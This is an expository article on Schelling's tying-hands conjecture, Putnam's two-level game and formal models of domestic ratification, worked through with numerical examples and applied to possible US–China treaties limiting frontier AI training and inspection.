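# Tying hands and the Schelling conjecture in AI negotiations

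## What the Schelling conjecture says

The Schelling conjecture holds that a negotiator gets better terms abroad when somebody at home, usually a legislature, would refuse to approve worse ones. It is named after the American economist Thomas Schelling, who published the argument in 1956. A president who faces a hostile Senate can turn down a demand by pointing to the votes, and so might get a better deal. A president with a loyal majority looks stronger, but the other government knows that this president could get almost any deal approved, and so has good reason to ask for more.

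The question now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments have started to discuss restrictions on developing, deploying or using advanced systems, and the checks that would go with them. Negotiators for the United States, China and the European Union all answer to someone at home, though to very different people.

### Schelling's argument

Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of a book on game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations with the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe, and kept seeing the idea in practice. This led him to write *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956).

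Schelling's essay deals with the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. Usually there is a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. If both know the range, then at any point inside it at least one of them would have settled for less, and the other knows that too, so logic alone doesn't determine the price. Schelling argued that the price depends on who can first give up the freedom to retreat, irreversibly and visibly. In bargaining, he wrote, "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate".

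Schelling gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Announcing $16,000 as a limit achieves nothing, since the seller knows the buyer would go higher. Now suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. The buyer still comes out $4,000 ahead at $16,000, but at $17,000 the house costs $22,000 in all, and the buyer does better to walk away. The seller can then take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling also recognized that the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the tactic depends on a third party who is hard to reach or has little reason to agree.

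A legislature can impose such a limit. If the US executive is free to strike the best bargain it can, its partners may believe that it would rather concede than let the talks fail, and it ends up conceding. But if a statute fixes its position and everyone can see that Congress will not reconvene in time to amend the statute, its partners can check that the position is firm, and they must choose between accepting it and getting no deal. Schelling saw the same tactic in union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks until the leaders could not accept a low offer even if they wanted to, and in governments that make public statements to rouse opinion at home that will not let them retreat. The tactic is usually called tying hands, which means creating, strengthening or pointing to a limit on one's own power to concede.

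Schelling acknowledged that the tactic has risks. A commitment works only if the other side hears of it and believes it, and neither party can be entirely sure how firm it is. Both sides can use the tactic, so two governments may bind themselves to positions that no single deal could satisfy. Public opinion may bind democracies and dictatorships to different degrees. A negotiator may also commit to a position that the other side cannot concede, and the talks then stall or collapse.

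In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which reprints the essay, Schelling contrasts this point with the familiar advice to choose good negotiators and give them full authority. He argues that a negotiator's power often rests on a "manifest inability to make concessions". Whether the other side can see this inability matters as much as the inability itself. The phrase "Schelling conjecture" came later, and Humphreys credits it in *Strategic Ratification* to a 1997 work by the political scientist Helen Milner.

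### Putnam's two-level game

Unlike a law fixed before the talks, a senate that votes afterward is made up of people with their own views, and Schelling said little about how those views shape a deal. The political scientist Robert Putnam took this up in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), where he described international negotiation as a game on two boards. Governments bargain with each other on one board, while each needs approval at home for the deal on the other, and a move that makes sense on one board can be ruinous on the other.

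Putnam used "ratification" to mean any domestic decision that a deal needs to take effect, whether or not the law requires it. A ratifier can be the US Senate, with its two-thirds vote on treaties, but also a ministry, an army or a trade union. Japan's military, for example, had a special say over the London Naval Treaty in 1930. Unions can withhold cooperation and so defeat an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund. Undemocratic states therefore have ratifiers too, although Putnam thought that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship would find it harder to convince others that they faced domestic pressure.

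Putnam's central concept is the win-set, all the deals that a country's ratifiers would accept over having no deal. Ratifiers compare a deal with no deal because they must vote the text up or down, and amending it would reopen the talks. The less they mind the no-deal outcome, the fewer deals they will accept. For this reason, Putnam expected large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to have small win-sets. The Senate's rules shrink the American win-set further, since 34 of 100 senators can block a treaty.

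From this he predicted that a stricter approval rule at home can get a country a better deal, but can also make any deal impossible. Suppose all possible deals lie on a scale from 0, the best for country X, to 100, the best for country Y. X's ratifiers will accept anything up to 70, and Y's will accept anything from 30 upwards, so a deal can fall anywhere between 30 and 70. If Y adopts a stricter approval rule and its ratifiers insist on at least 50, the possible deals run from 50 to 70, and Y has lost only the deals that were worst for it. If Y tightens the rule again and its ratifiers insist on at least 80, no deal is possible, because X's ratifiers won't accept anything above 70, even though both countries could have gained from a deal.

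A smaller win-set can therefore improve a country's share, but if it shrinks too far, the two sides cannot agree. It may also change nothing, for example if Y's floor rises from 30 to 50 when the two governments would have settled at 60 anyway. Humphreys adds that a smaller win-set can rule out good outcomes as well as bad ones. This ambiguity prompted a long series of formal models from 1993 onwards.

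A small win-set also makes a country a less reliable partner. Putnam distinguished ordinary cheating from involuntary defection, in which domestic actors stop a government from carrying out a deal its negotiator wanted. In his standard example, from the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused.

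Partners who remember such episodes will demand better terms to cover the risk. Suppose country B must act first, giving up 6, to receive benefits worth 10 once A's legislature approves. If approval is certain, B gains 4. If the odds are even, B's expected benefit is only 5, so it will refuse unless A raises the benefits above 12. The doubts about ratification that were supposed to help A now force it to offer more, and B has a motive to exaggerate them.

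A negotiator therefore wants the other side to believe that the proposed deal will certainly pass and that one slightly better for the other side will not. Putnam called such a win-set "kinky". He thought Jimmy Carter created this impression before the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, when Carter sent the Senate leader Robert Byrd to Germany and persuaded Chancellor Helmut Schmidt that immediate decontrol of American oil prices was politically impossible but decontrol by 1981 could be done.

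What people at home disagree about also matters. Putnam argued that in arms talks, nearly everyone on one side wants deeper cuts by the opponent, but they disagree about how much risk of failure to accept to get them. In such talks, a negotiator can use a hawkish ratifier, one that would accept fewer deals than the negotiator would, as an implicit threat. In other disputes, critics want opposite changes. Some Americans opposed the Versailles Treaty of 1919 as too harsh on Germany and others as too lenient, so a tougher treaty would have won some votes and lost others. Negotiations over AI limits probably involve both kinds of dispute. Few American legislators would object to closer inspection of Chinese data centres, but a lower ceiling on training could please those who fear the technology and alarm those who fear losing the lead.

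### Having a constraint, invoking it and gaining from it

Arguments about tied hands often conflate three claims: that a domestic constraint exists, that negotiators invoke it, and that invoking it changes the terms. Each can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

A constitutional veto constrains a negotiator only if the ratifier is willing to reject something the negotiator would accept. The evidence would be the approval rule together with the ratifiers' views on particular terms, preferably from before anyone had a reason to use those views as a bargaining argument. The Senate's rejection of the Versailles Treaty can be mistaken for a case of a legislature tying a president. By Putnam's account, perhaps 80 per cent of senators would have approved the treaty with certain reservations, and the main allies would have accepted those reservations, but Woodrow Wilson refused.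 A leader's public position can also mislead, as in 1978, when Schmidt posed as reluctant to stimulate the German economy, a policy he privately favoured.

Records of what negotiators said to each other can show whether they invoked a constraint. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators, and Carter wrote to their leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would endanger ratification. These warnings are good evidence that the Americans invoked a constraint. Minutes and letters from both sides are better evidence than memoirs, and they can also count against the theory. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, used new archival research on the Vietnam War talks to challenge Putnam's account. Motive is harder to establish, and Schelling himself warned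 that an observer can seldom tell a calculated use of the tactic from an intuitive or accidental one.

The third claim, the conjecture itself, is the hardest to test because it concerns what the same governments would have agreed without the constraint. Putnam's most striking example comes from the 1954 talks over Trieste, a city that both Italy and Yugoslavia claimed. The weak Italian government pleaded that it could lose the next election unless it got something, and the British negotiator later recalled that this card "almost always took a trick". His account is first-hand, but it is one man's judgement of why concessions were made, and his side may have had its own reasons for wanting the Italian government to survive. Stronger evidence would come from comparing similar negotiations under different constraints, or from an experiment that assigned the constraints at random.

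It would also have to count failed negotiations. A study that looks only at signed agreements will overstate the support for the conjecture, because it leaves out the talks that a small win-set caused to fail or kept from starting.

The claims differ widely in practice because governments read each other's politics badly. Schelling's argument depends on the other side being able to see the constraint, but Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about domestic politics abroad. A government may therefore gain nothing from a real constraint because the other side doesn't notice it, or succeed by inventing one.

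### What AI negotiations could cover

The least demanding subject under negotiation is a channel for reporting incidents. The United States and China agreed to create one in September 2026, though Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it. Tied hands should matter little here because a channel gives the two sides few gains to divide and operates mostly out of public view. Schelling pointed out that a negotiator cannot stake a public reputation on an outcome the public never sees.

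Limits on training, by contrast, come close to the single scale in Putnam's diagram. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes restrictions on the size of new training runs, which could range from mild limits that slow development to severe ones that stop it. Timing is also negotiable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

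Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes what such a treaty might contain. China and the members of NATO would sign it. It would cap the computing power that a developer may use to train an AI system, which would slow progress without halting it, since data and algorithms would keep improving. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for raising the cap, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Any of them could withdraw after extraordinary events on four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. Finke assumes that no signatory could physically stop another from breaking the cap, so governments would comply mainly to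 protect their reputations.

Nearly all of these terms are open to bargaining, and the five-year review would add a second round. Ratifiers who had reluctantly accepted the original treaty might then get another chance to refuse. If the governments failed to agree at that point, the limits would end, so whichever government minded that least would gain bargaining power.

Governments could also restrict what AI systems do. Finke mentions limits on systems that can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks without human help, but sees a problem in defining these abilities so that the limits are hard to evade. Any of these limits would require inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty led by the United States and China, would let each country verify compliance independently and make both the first members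 of a governing council. Domestic constraints may have their strongest effect on inspection. Schelling observed that convincing commitments usually rest on a principle, because a number offers no natural place to stop. A senate could hold firm on "no foreign inspectors in our data centres" far more easily than on a specific amount of computing power.

The United States could also offer to loosen its controls on chip exports in return for Chinese concessions on training limits or inspection. Putnam would expect such packages to widen the range of possible agreements, since a gain on one subject can win votes for a loss on another. But Schelling argued that adding a second subject weakens a negotiator who relies on tied hands, because it gives that negotiator a way out of the commitment. If Washington insists that the Senate will never accept a given cap, Beijing can ask what the Senate would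 accept if looser chip controls were part of the deal.

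## When a domestic veto improves or worsens the deal

Putnam's diagram shows which deals can still be ratified when a ratifier becomes stricter, but not which of those deals the two governments will choose, so it can't show whether the stricter country ends up better off. Formal models of this question give different results, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about what the ratifier wants and what happens after it refuses.

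A small example makes most of the models easy to compare. Two states, A and B, must split 100 points, and both get zero if the talks fail. Everyone knows what everyone else would accept, so nobody can bluff.

### Splitting 100 points

To predict the split, a model must include a rule for how bargaining ends. The most common one is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It selects the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If A gets x points, B gets 100 − x, and the product x(100 − x) is largest at x = 50, where it equals 2,500. At 60–40 it is 2,400, and at 80–20 it is 1,600. The two states therefore split the points equally.

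Nash listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet and proved that only this rule meets them all, so his argument holds even though real negotiators don't multiply their gains. For example, the two sides shouldn't accept a deal if another would give them both more points, and if their positions are identical they should get the same. Another condition matters more for ratifiers. If somebody removes deals that the two sides wouldn't have chosen anyway, their choice should stay the same.

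Suppose that A's legislature must approve the deal and will reject anything that gives A less than 40 points. This veto rules out only deals that the negotiators would not have chosen, so they still split the points equally. If the legislature insists on 60, the equal split is no longer available. Among the remaining deals, the product of the two shares falls as A's share rises, from 2,400 at 60 to 2,100 at 70, so the two sides settle at 60–40, and the veto moves 10 points from B to A.

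Then B also gets a ratifier, which demands at least 45. The two minimums add up to 105, so no split can satisfy both, and each state gets zero.

| Least A's ratifier will accept | Least B's ratifier will accept | Possible shares for A | Result (A–B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no ratifier | no ratifier | 0 to 100 | 50–50 |
| 40 | no ratifier | 40 to 100 | 50–50 |
| 60 | no ratifier | 60 to 100 | 60–40 |
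| 60 | 30 | 60 to 70 | 60–40 |
| 45 | 45 | 45 to 55 | 50–50 |
| 60 | 45 | none | 0–0 |

This simple version doesn't explain what limits the effect. If A's ratifier demanded 99 points, B would still do better by taking 1 than by taking nothing, so the predicted split is 99–1, but governments can't get deals like that just by having a greedy enough legislature. It also doesn't explain why a ratifier would vote down 50 points when the alternative is zero. Perhaps the ratifier gets something out of having no deal, as most of the models assume, or perhaps it expects a better offer after it refuses.

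### The first models

*When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida 1993) was an early attempt to model Putnam's account mathematically. In the model, negotiators divide a pie, and each cares only about its own slice. Only one of them needs approval at home, and the ratifier's sole role is to vote yes or no.

His main finding is that the effect of a domestic constraint depends on who is uncertain about what. If the two governments are unsure about each other but each understands its own politics, the constraint may or may not add bargaining power, as with the minimums of 40 and 60 above. It doesn't endanger ratification, because a negotiator who knows what the legislature wants won't sign a deal it would reject. Ratification becomes uncertain only when negotiators don't know what their own ratifiers will accept.

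Even then the constraint can help A. Suppose A's legislature will probably insist on 60 points, but there is a 1-in-20 chance it will insist on 70. A deal at 70 would certainly pass, and the product of the two sides' gains would be 2,100 (70 × 30). A deal at 60 would pass 19 times in 20, so A can expect 57 points and B 38, for a product of 2,166 (57 × 38). The second product is higher, so the negotiators sign at 60 and accept the small risk of defeat. A's expected 57 is still more than the 50 it would get without a legislature, which matches Iida's conclusion that constrained negotiators may do better on average even though some of their deals fail.

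Members of a legislature rarely agree on the minimum they would accept. In *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (Iida 1996), each domestic ratifier has its own minimum for the country's share, and under majority voting the outcome depends on the middle one. Suppose five legislators in country A would accept no less than 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 points. A deal that gives A 50 points gets the three votes needed for a simple majority, so the legislature doesn't change it. If the constitution requires four votes, the deal must give A 60 points, so the voting rule alone gets the country 10 more.

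If a veto is so useful, we might expect leaders to create one. Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, modelled a negotiator who can give someone else, such as a ministry, a veto over the deal. Mo found that when the foreign government is unsure what the negotiator wants, the negotiator refuses a veto only to people whose preferences are extremely different from the negotiator's own, and grants one to a surprisingly wide range of others. Granting a veto is attractive partly because it gives the foreign government information about the negotiator, which matters for the problem of bluffing.

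### When the legislature is too hawkish

So far we have assumed that A's leader wants as many points as possible. *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (Milner and Rosendorff, 1997) drops this assumption. In its model of trade talks, the executive and the legislature want different levels of protection for domestic industry. The further apart these levels are, the more divided the government is and the more protectionist the agreement becomes. The executive can point to a hawkish legislature to get more from the foreign country, but only if the legislature is not too hawkish.

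A tougher legislature helps A's leader only up to a limit. Suppose each point stands for some protection that A's industries keep, and A's leader would ideally like 65, because more protection would hurt consumers and exporters too much. Left alone, the two leaders would settle at 50, which is 15 points too low for A's leader. A legislature that insists on 60 brings the deal within 5 points of the leader's ideal. One that insists on 80 makes the deal 15 points too high, so the leader is no better off than with no legislature. If it insists on 85, the leader would be better off without it.

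By ordinary standards A has still "won" at 85, since the foreign government has conceded a great deal. But the leader has lost, because only the legislature wanted those concessions. Reviewing these models in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, König and Slapin (2004) write that once the leader and the legislature are too divided, the outcome mostly reflects what the legislature wants.

Milner and Rosendorff then added an election to their model, which leaves the executive unsure exactly what the legislature will accept. In this version, more division makes ratification more likely to fail, makes the expected agreement more protectionist, and reduces the executive's influence over the foreign country. These results count against the Schelling conjecture. The evidence was thin. König and Slapin point out that Milner and Rosendorff reported only the near-failure of the North American Free Trade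 Agreement in the US Congress and the Canadian parliament.

Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, objected that their model, when combined with the Nash solution, leaves no room for compromise, which he argued should be expected of negotiators to some extent. A ratifier whose minimum is too low to matter under one reasonable rule can shift the deal under another. Under a well-known alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. If A's ratifier demands at least 40 points, A can still hope for 100, but B can hope for only 60. Each then gets five-eighths of its best case, which gives A 62.5 points and B 37.5. The Nash solution would have left them at 50–50.

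### Who controls the no-deal outcome

A legislature that insists on 60 points must have some reason to prefer failure to 59. Pahre (2001), in *Divided Government and International Cooperation in Austria-Hungary, Sweden-Norway and the European Union*, examined what a country does after talks break down and who decides it. If a trade agreement fails, the government may be free to set the tariff itself, or the law may leave that decision to the legislature.

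According to König and Slapin, Pahre found that a government gains from a hawkish legislature when the government controls the no-deal outcome. When the legislature controls it, his predictions are the same as Milner and Rosendorff's, so a hawkish legislature helps only up to a point. In the earlier example, a leader who wants 65 points and controls the no-deal outcome can make it just attractive enough for the legislature to insist on 65 and no more. If the legislature controls the outcome, it can choose one it likes so much that it insists on 85.

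Pahre also disputed the common view that divided government makes international agreements less likely. Division makes ratification harder, but it can also make the no-deal outcome worse, which leads people who fear that outcome to accept more deals. In the deadlocked example, A's ratifier wanted 60 points and B's wanted 45. If A's leader and legislature disagree so badly that failed talks would leave A with no workable policy, the legislature might settle for 55, making a 55–45 deal possible.

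A good alternative to a deal gets A more than a strict ratifier does. Suppose that A would receive 60 points without a deal, while B would still receive zero. A's gain from a deal is then only the part above 60, so the two sides maximise (x − 60)(100 − x), where x is A's share, and A gets 80. If A instead has no such alternative but has a ratifier who rejects anything below 60, A gets only 60. A government that wants better terms may therefore gain more from improving what it would have if the talks fail than from a domestic veto.

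### When both sides have a ratifier

Most early models constrained only one side, an odd assumption when both governments have critics at home. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, gave both negotiators a ratifier. He found that if one side's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the highly constrained side gets a better deal than it would if neither were constrained, and the other side gets a worse one. In the 100-point example, A's ratifier demands 60 and B's demands 30, and the result is 60–40. B's ratifier doesn't help B because it would have accepted 40 anyway.

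B therefore needs a ratifier strict enough to affect the deal, and A has the same incentive. If both governments choose strict ratifiers, they can deadlock, as Schelling warned, even if each chose a minimum that would have worked well against an unconstrained opponent.

When the two minimums leave room for a deal, they can make the outcome fairer. In Iida's 1996 model, constraints on both sides lead to relatively equal deals. If both ratifiers demand at least 45, A's share must be between 45 and 55, so even if A's negotiator is far more skilful than B's, A can gain only 5 points over an equal split.

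These results weaken when each side is unsure how constrained the other is. In Tarar's model, the outcome can then be the exact opposite of what the Schelling conjecture predicts, and the two sides can delay an agreement long enough that both would have been better off without any ratifiers. A high constraint is still sometimes an advantage.

### Ratifiers who hold out for a better deal

A ratifier in these models typically compares the proposed deal with no deal. If it prefers every possible deal to failure, it approves whatever the negotiators bring home and has no influence. Humphreys rejected this conclusion in his 2007 model, arguing that a ratifier that expects talks to continue after a no vote will compare the present deal with the next one.

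In his model, the two negotiators take turns making proposals. A proposal that the other negotiator accepts goes to the ratifier, and the bargaining ends if the ratifier approves it. If the other negotiator or the ratifier refuses, time passes and the other negotiator makes the next proposal. Everyone, including the ratifier, regards permanent failure as the worst outcome and would rather have a given deal now than later. A proposal therefore passes if the other negotiator and the ratifier both like it at least as much as waiting for the next round's offer.

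Suppose the leaders of A and B each lose 5 per cent of a deal's value with every round of delay. Without a ratifier, whoever proposes gets about 51 points and the other leader about 49. Now suppose A has a ratifier who receives 1 per cent of whatever A gets and loses only 1 per cent of its value with each round.

B starts by offering A 48.7 points, and A's leader would accept. But if the ratifier refuses, A will propose next and get 51.3, which is worth 50.8 to the ratifier after the delay. So the ratifier refuses 48.7, although it would much rather have 48.7 than nothing, and B has to offer 50.8 instead. B now expects less when it proposes, so it will accept less when A proposes, and A can keep 53.2. The ratifier then holds out for 99 per cent of that, which is 52.7, and B has to raise its offer again. Each increase leads to another until A gets about 83 points when B proposes and about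 84 when A does.

The outcome is the same as if B were bargaining with the ratifier alone. The shift is large because the ratifier is more patient than A's leader, and any stake above zero would have the same effect as its 1 per cent. If the ratifier lost 4 per cent with each round of delay, A would get only 55 to 57 points, and if it were no more patient than the leader, it would have no effect. It would also have no effect if it had no stake in A's share, because it couldn't gain anything by waiting. This is the case when two leaders split a sum of money and keep it all for themselves. Humphreys suggested that earlier writers found ratifiers irrelevant partly because they had modelled bargaining in this way, which is unrealistic because treaties usually affect people who didn't negotiate them.

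So far the ratifier and the leader have wanted the same thing and differed only in patience. Governments usually negotiate over several issues at once, so a ratifier can disagree with its own leader about some of them. Earlier models often restricted negotiators to the packages that would have been efficient without a ratifier. *Political Regimes and International Trade* (Dai 2002) criticised this assumption in a dispute over whether pairs of democracies agree on lower trade barriers. The assumption makes negotiators short-sighted, because a package that is inefficient for the leaders may win the ratifier's vote with the least loss to them.

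Humphreys worked through a case with two issues. On the first, A's leader wants 20 on a scale from 0 to 30 and B's leader wants 10. They agree on the second, and all the players are equally patient. Without a ratifier, they settle at about 16 when A proposes and about 14 when B does. Now suppose A has a ratifier who agrees with both leaders on the second issue but wants 30 on the first. When B proposes, it has to offer about 19 to stop the ratifier from waiting for A's turn. When A proposes, it can ask for its ideal of 20, and B accepts because waiting would bring B only a slightly better result. A's leader gets almost everything it wants because the ratifier is more extreme than the leader on the issue in dispute.

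Disagreement on the second issue has the opposite effect. Suppose governments A and B argue over how much computing power AI developers may use, but both want inspectors to report in private. If A's legislature wants the reports published, B can win its support by agreeing to publication, without giving A's leader anything on computing power. A leader therefore does best with a legislature that is tougher on the disputed issue and otherwise agrees with the leader. For the same reason, A benefits if B's ratifier wants something on a separate issue that A can grant.

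Humphreys proved that a domestic veto helps the negotiator across a wide range of preferences, provided the ratifier prefers the home side's offers strongly enough to wait for them. A ratifier who prefers the foreign side's offers helps the foreign side in the same way. He found exceptions when the negotiators are very impatient and there are few efficient ways to divide the gains. Then each can propose its own favourite deal, and the other will accept it because waiting would be worse.

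In his example of such a case, each round of delay reduces a deal's value by 60 per cent for the negotiators but by only 1 per cent for A's ratifier. Without the ratifier, B proposes its favourite deal, which is worth 9 to A's leader and 10 to B's. The ratifier would rather wait for A's favourite deal, so B concedes a little on the issue where A and B disagree and more on a second issue that matters a lot to the ratifier. A's leader strongly dislikes the second concession. The resulting deal is worth only 8.3 to A's leader and 9.7 to B's, so the ratifier has made both leaders worse off.

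### The objection that anything can happen

Thomas Hammond and Brandon Prins had reached a much more complicated conclusion in a 1999 conference paper. They worked out which deals were possible under many arrangements of the positions of the negotiators, the ratifiers and the existing policy. They found that a ratifier could help or hurt either negotiator, or both, and that it could help a weak bargainer in the same situation where it would hurt a strong one.

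A ratifier who dislikes extremes produces this last result. Suppose that A's leader wants as many points as possible, but A's legislature will accept only deals that give A between 50 and 70, because a more one-sided deal would bring obligations that the legislators don't want. A weak leader who would have settled for 40 gets 50, while a strong leader who would have got 80 gets only 70. Whether the veto helps therefore depends on the deal the leader would have reached without it.

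König and Slapin sum up the conclusion as "anything is possible", meaning that researchers may find positive or negative effects depending on which cases they choose. Hug and König (2002) suggested that this might also explain why the case studies in a 1993 book that Putnam co-edited gave hardly any general support to the simple version of his theory.

Humphreys replied that their conclusion depends on a ratifier that can only accept or reject a deal. In trade talks, peace talks and bargaining between a president and two legislative chambers, a rejection often reopens the negotiation. If failure would also hurt everyone, the ratifier will use its veto to get a better deal, and the effects become predictable again. He reinterpreted two older models on this basis. In a 1994 model by Mo, tighter domestic constraints could hurt a negotiator, but only because domestic rivals might take over the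 negotiation. In a 2005 model by Tarar, constraints hurt some leaders because the ratifiers would receive a payoff if they refused a deal. Without that payoff, ratifiers had no effect on those leaders.

Humphreys's reply doesn't refute Hammond and Prins, because the two sides describe different situations, and he limited his result to talks whose failure would hurt everyone. If a legislature is content without a deal, or if the foreign government won't come back after a rejection, the outcome still depends on which deals the legislature rules out. Negotiations over AI limits could involve both kinds of ratifier. A senator who fears uncontrolled AI systems but thinks a better treaty is available might vote no to get it. One who expects the United States to win an unrestricted race may be happy for the talks to fail, and slightly better terms may not change that senator's vote.

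### Who gets the gain

A country, its leader and its ratifier can fare differently under the same deal. In the protection example, a legislature that insisted on 85 got what it wanted while its leader lost. Similarly, Milner and Rosendorff (1996) found in *Trade Negotiations, Information and Domestic Politics* that as government becomes more divided, cooperation becomes less likely, but the legislature is better off when cooperation does occur.

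The effect of a domestic veto varies most clearly with whether the leader and the ratifiers depend on different voters. Tarar (2005), in *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, compared a nationally elected president, who benefits from anything the country gains, with a leader whose voters differ from those of the legislators who must approve the deal. A prime minister whose coalition partners have opposing supporters can be this second kind of leader. Tarar found that constraints help the president and can hurt the prime minister.

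In the 100-point example, suppose A's legislators demand that 60 points go to their own districts. A president who values every point the country gets will settle for 60, which is 10 more than without the legislators. A prime minister whose voters live elsewhere values only the points above 60. The two sides therefore maximise (x − 60)(100 − x), and A gets 80, of which the prime minister's voters receive 20. Without the constraint, those voters could have had all 50 of A's points. The country gets 20 more points under the prime minister than under the president, but the prime minister has reason to resent the constraint because it leaves their voters with 30 fewer. A researcher who looked only at the country's share would still count this as a success for the conjecture.

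A leader may still be willing to give up part of the gains in exchange for a constraint. In Humphreys's model, A's leader could promise the patient ratifier more than a third of A's points and still end up with more than by negotiating alone. Humphreys concluded that a negotiator would do well to promise a patient ratifier a share of the gains.

Yoo and Sethi, in *Group Bargaining*, studied how gains are divided among the members of a country or other group. In their model, requiring a larger majority for ratification raises the group's total expected gain and makes its division more equal. Leaving the talks to a delegation lowers the total and makes the division less equal, though adding members to the delegation reduces the inequality. Larger groups get no more in total, and their members share the gain less equally.

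Voters might also try to get better terms by electing a tougher negotiator. *The Art of Compromise* (Gallego and Scoones, 2005) models talks between two parliamentary states with three parties each, where an election in one state decides who negotiates and who votes on the deal. In the model, agreements favour whichever legislative representative is least willing to compromise. But the agreements don't always correspond to the parties' positions, so replacing one party's negotiator with another's may not move the deal in the expected direction.

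All of this assumes that somebody at home has a real vote on the deal. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) notes that formal ratification of international agreements is rare, and its model replaces the ratification vote in the other models with an election. In this model, the leader has to satisfy voters to stay in office, and different electoral circumstances lead to different agreements.

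## Promises, elections and claims the other side cannot check

In the 100-point examples so far, everyone knew what everyone else would accept, but real governments rarely know this. A negotiator who cites trouble at home is often describing something the other side can't check, such as a party that would revolt, an election the leader would lose or an army that would object. Any of these can stop a deal without a formal vote, but a negotiator can also invent them.

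### Why bare claims carry little information

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 points. B makes one final offer, and both get zero if A's ratifier rejects it. The ratifier needs either 50 points for A (lenient) or 70 (strict), and only A knows which. If B offers 70, the ratifier accepts in either case and B keeps 30. If B offers 50, it keeps 50 when the ratifier is lenient and gets nothing when the ratifier is strict. If B thinks the ratifier is strict with probability p, the low offer is worth 50(1 − p) to B on average, which falls to 30 when p reaches 0.4. B therefore offers 70 only if it thinks the chance of a strict ratifier is at least 40 per cent.

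At 25 per cent, the low offer of 50 is worth 37.5 to B, so B makes it and the talks fail a quarter of the time. Those failures are wasteful because everyone involved would have been better off with a 70–30 split than with no deal.

A negotiator with a strict ratifier cannot prevent this by telling B the truth, because a negotiator with a lenient ratifier has reason to make the same claim. B would offer 70 instead of 50 if it believed the claim, and either negotiator can make it without penalty. B therefore learns nothing from the claim and still offers 50, so the liar gains nothing and the honest negotiator still gets no deal.

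B would have some reason to believe the claim if enough negotiators refused to lie. Out of 80 such talks, 20 would involve a strict ratifier and 60 a lenient one. If half of the 60 negotiators with lenient ratifiers kept quiet, B would hear 50 claims, and 20 of them, or 40 per cent, would be true. That is just enough for B to offer 70. But each negotiator who kept quiet would give up 20 points, so this honesty is unlikely to last unless liars expect B to catch them.

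A government can also benefit from a constraint it doesn't have, even if it never claims to have it. If half of all ratifiers were strict and B couldn't tell which, B would offer every country 70 points. A country with a lenient ratifier would then get 20 points more than if B knew its ratifier was lenient.

Schelling pointed out that it is easier to prove something true than something false. A buyer who can't afford a house can show the seller audited accounts. A government with a strict legislature can point to past votes or to a law already in force. A letter from legislators who promise to vote no is weaker evidence, since they may have signed it to help their own negotiator. Schelling advised negotiators who had no proof because their claim was false to make the claim true.

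### Public commitments

A leader can tie their own hands by promising in public to get certain terms. If breaking the promise would lose the leader support at home, accepting worse terms becomes less attractive. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost, but they disagree about why voters would impose it. Voters may feel that the leader has dishonoured the country or looks incompetent, or they may worry that other governments will stop believing the country's threats. They might also punish broken promises because doing so strengthens their leader's bargaining position abroad.

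*Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (Leventoğlu and Tarar, 2005) models two leaders who can each make such a promise before they negotiate. In the model, a promise gives a leader bargaining power if breaking it would harm that leader. But if breaking a promise would harm both leaders to a similar degree, both make demands so high that no deal can meet them both, and both end up worse off than if neither had promised anything.

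The 100-point example can reproduce this result. Suppose a leader loses half a point for each point a deal falls short of their promise, but loses nothing extra by walking away. A's leader promises 60 points and B's leader promises nothing. A's leader then values the old equal split at 45, so the product of the two sides' gains is 45 × 50, or 2,250. A 60–40 split raises the product to 60 × 40, or 2,400, the highest possible, so the Nash solution gives A the full 60.

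If B's leader also promises 60, the positions are symmetrical again and the two sides split the points equally. Each leader falls 10 points short of the promise and loses support worth 5 points.

| Who promises 60 points | Split (A–B) | Value to A's leader | Value to B's leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 50–50 | 50 | 50 |
| A only | 60–40 | 60 | 40 |
| B only | 40–60 | 40 | 60 |
| both | 50–50 | 45 | 45 |

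A's leader does better by promising, whether or not B's leader does. Promising gets A's leader 60 instead of 50 if B's leader stays silent, and 45 instead of 40 if B's leader also promises. B's leader faces the same choice, so both promise and each gets 45, although each would get 50 if both stayed silent. A leader can also promise too much. If A's leader alone promised 80, A would get about 63 points, but the leader would lose about 8 for breaking the promise, leaving 55 instead of 60.

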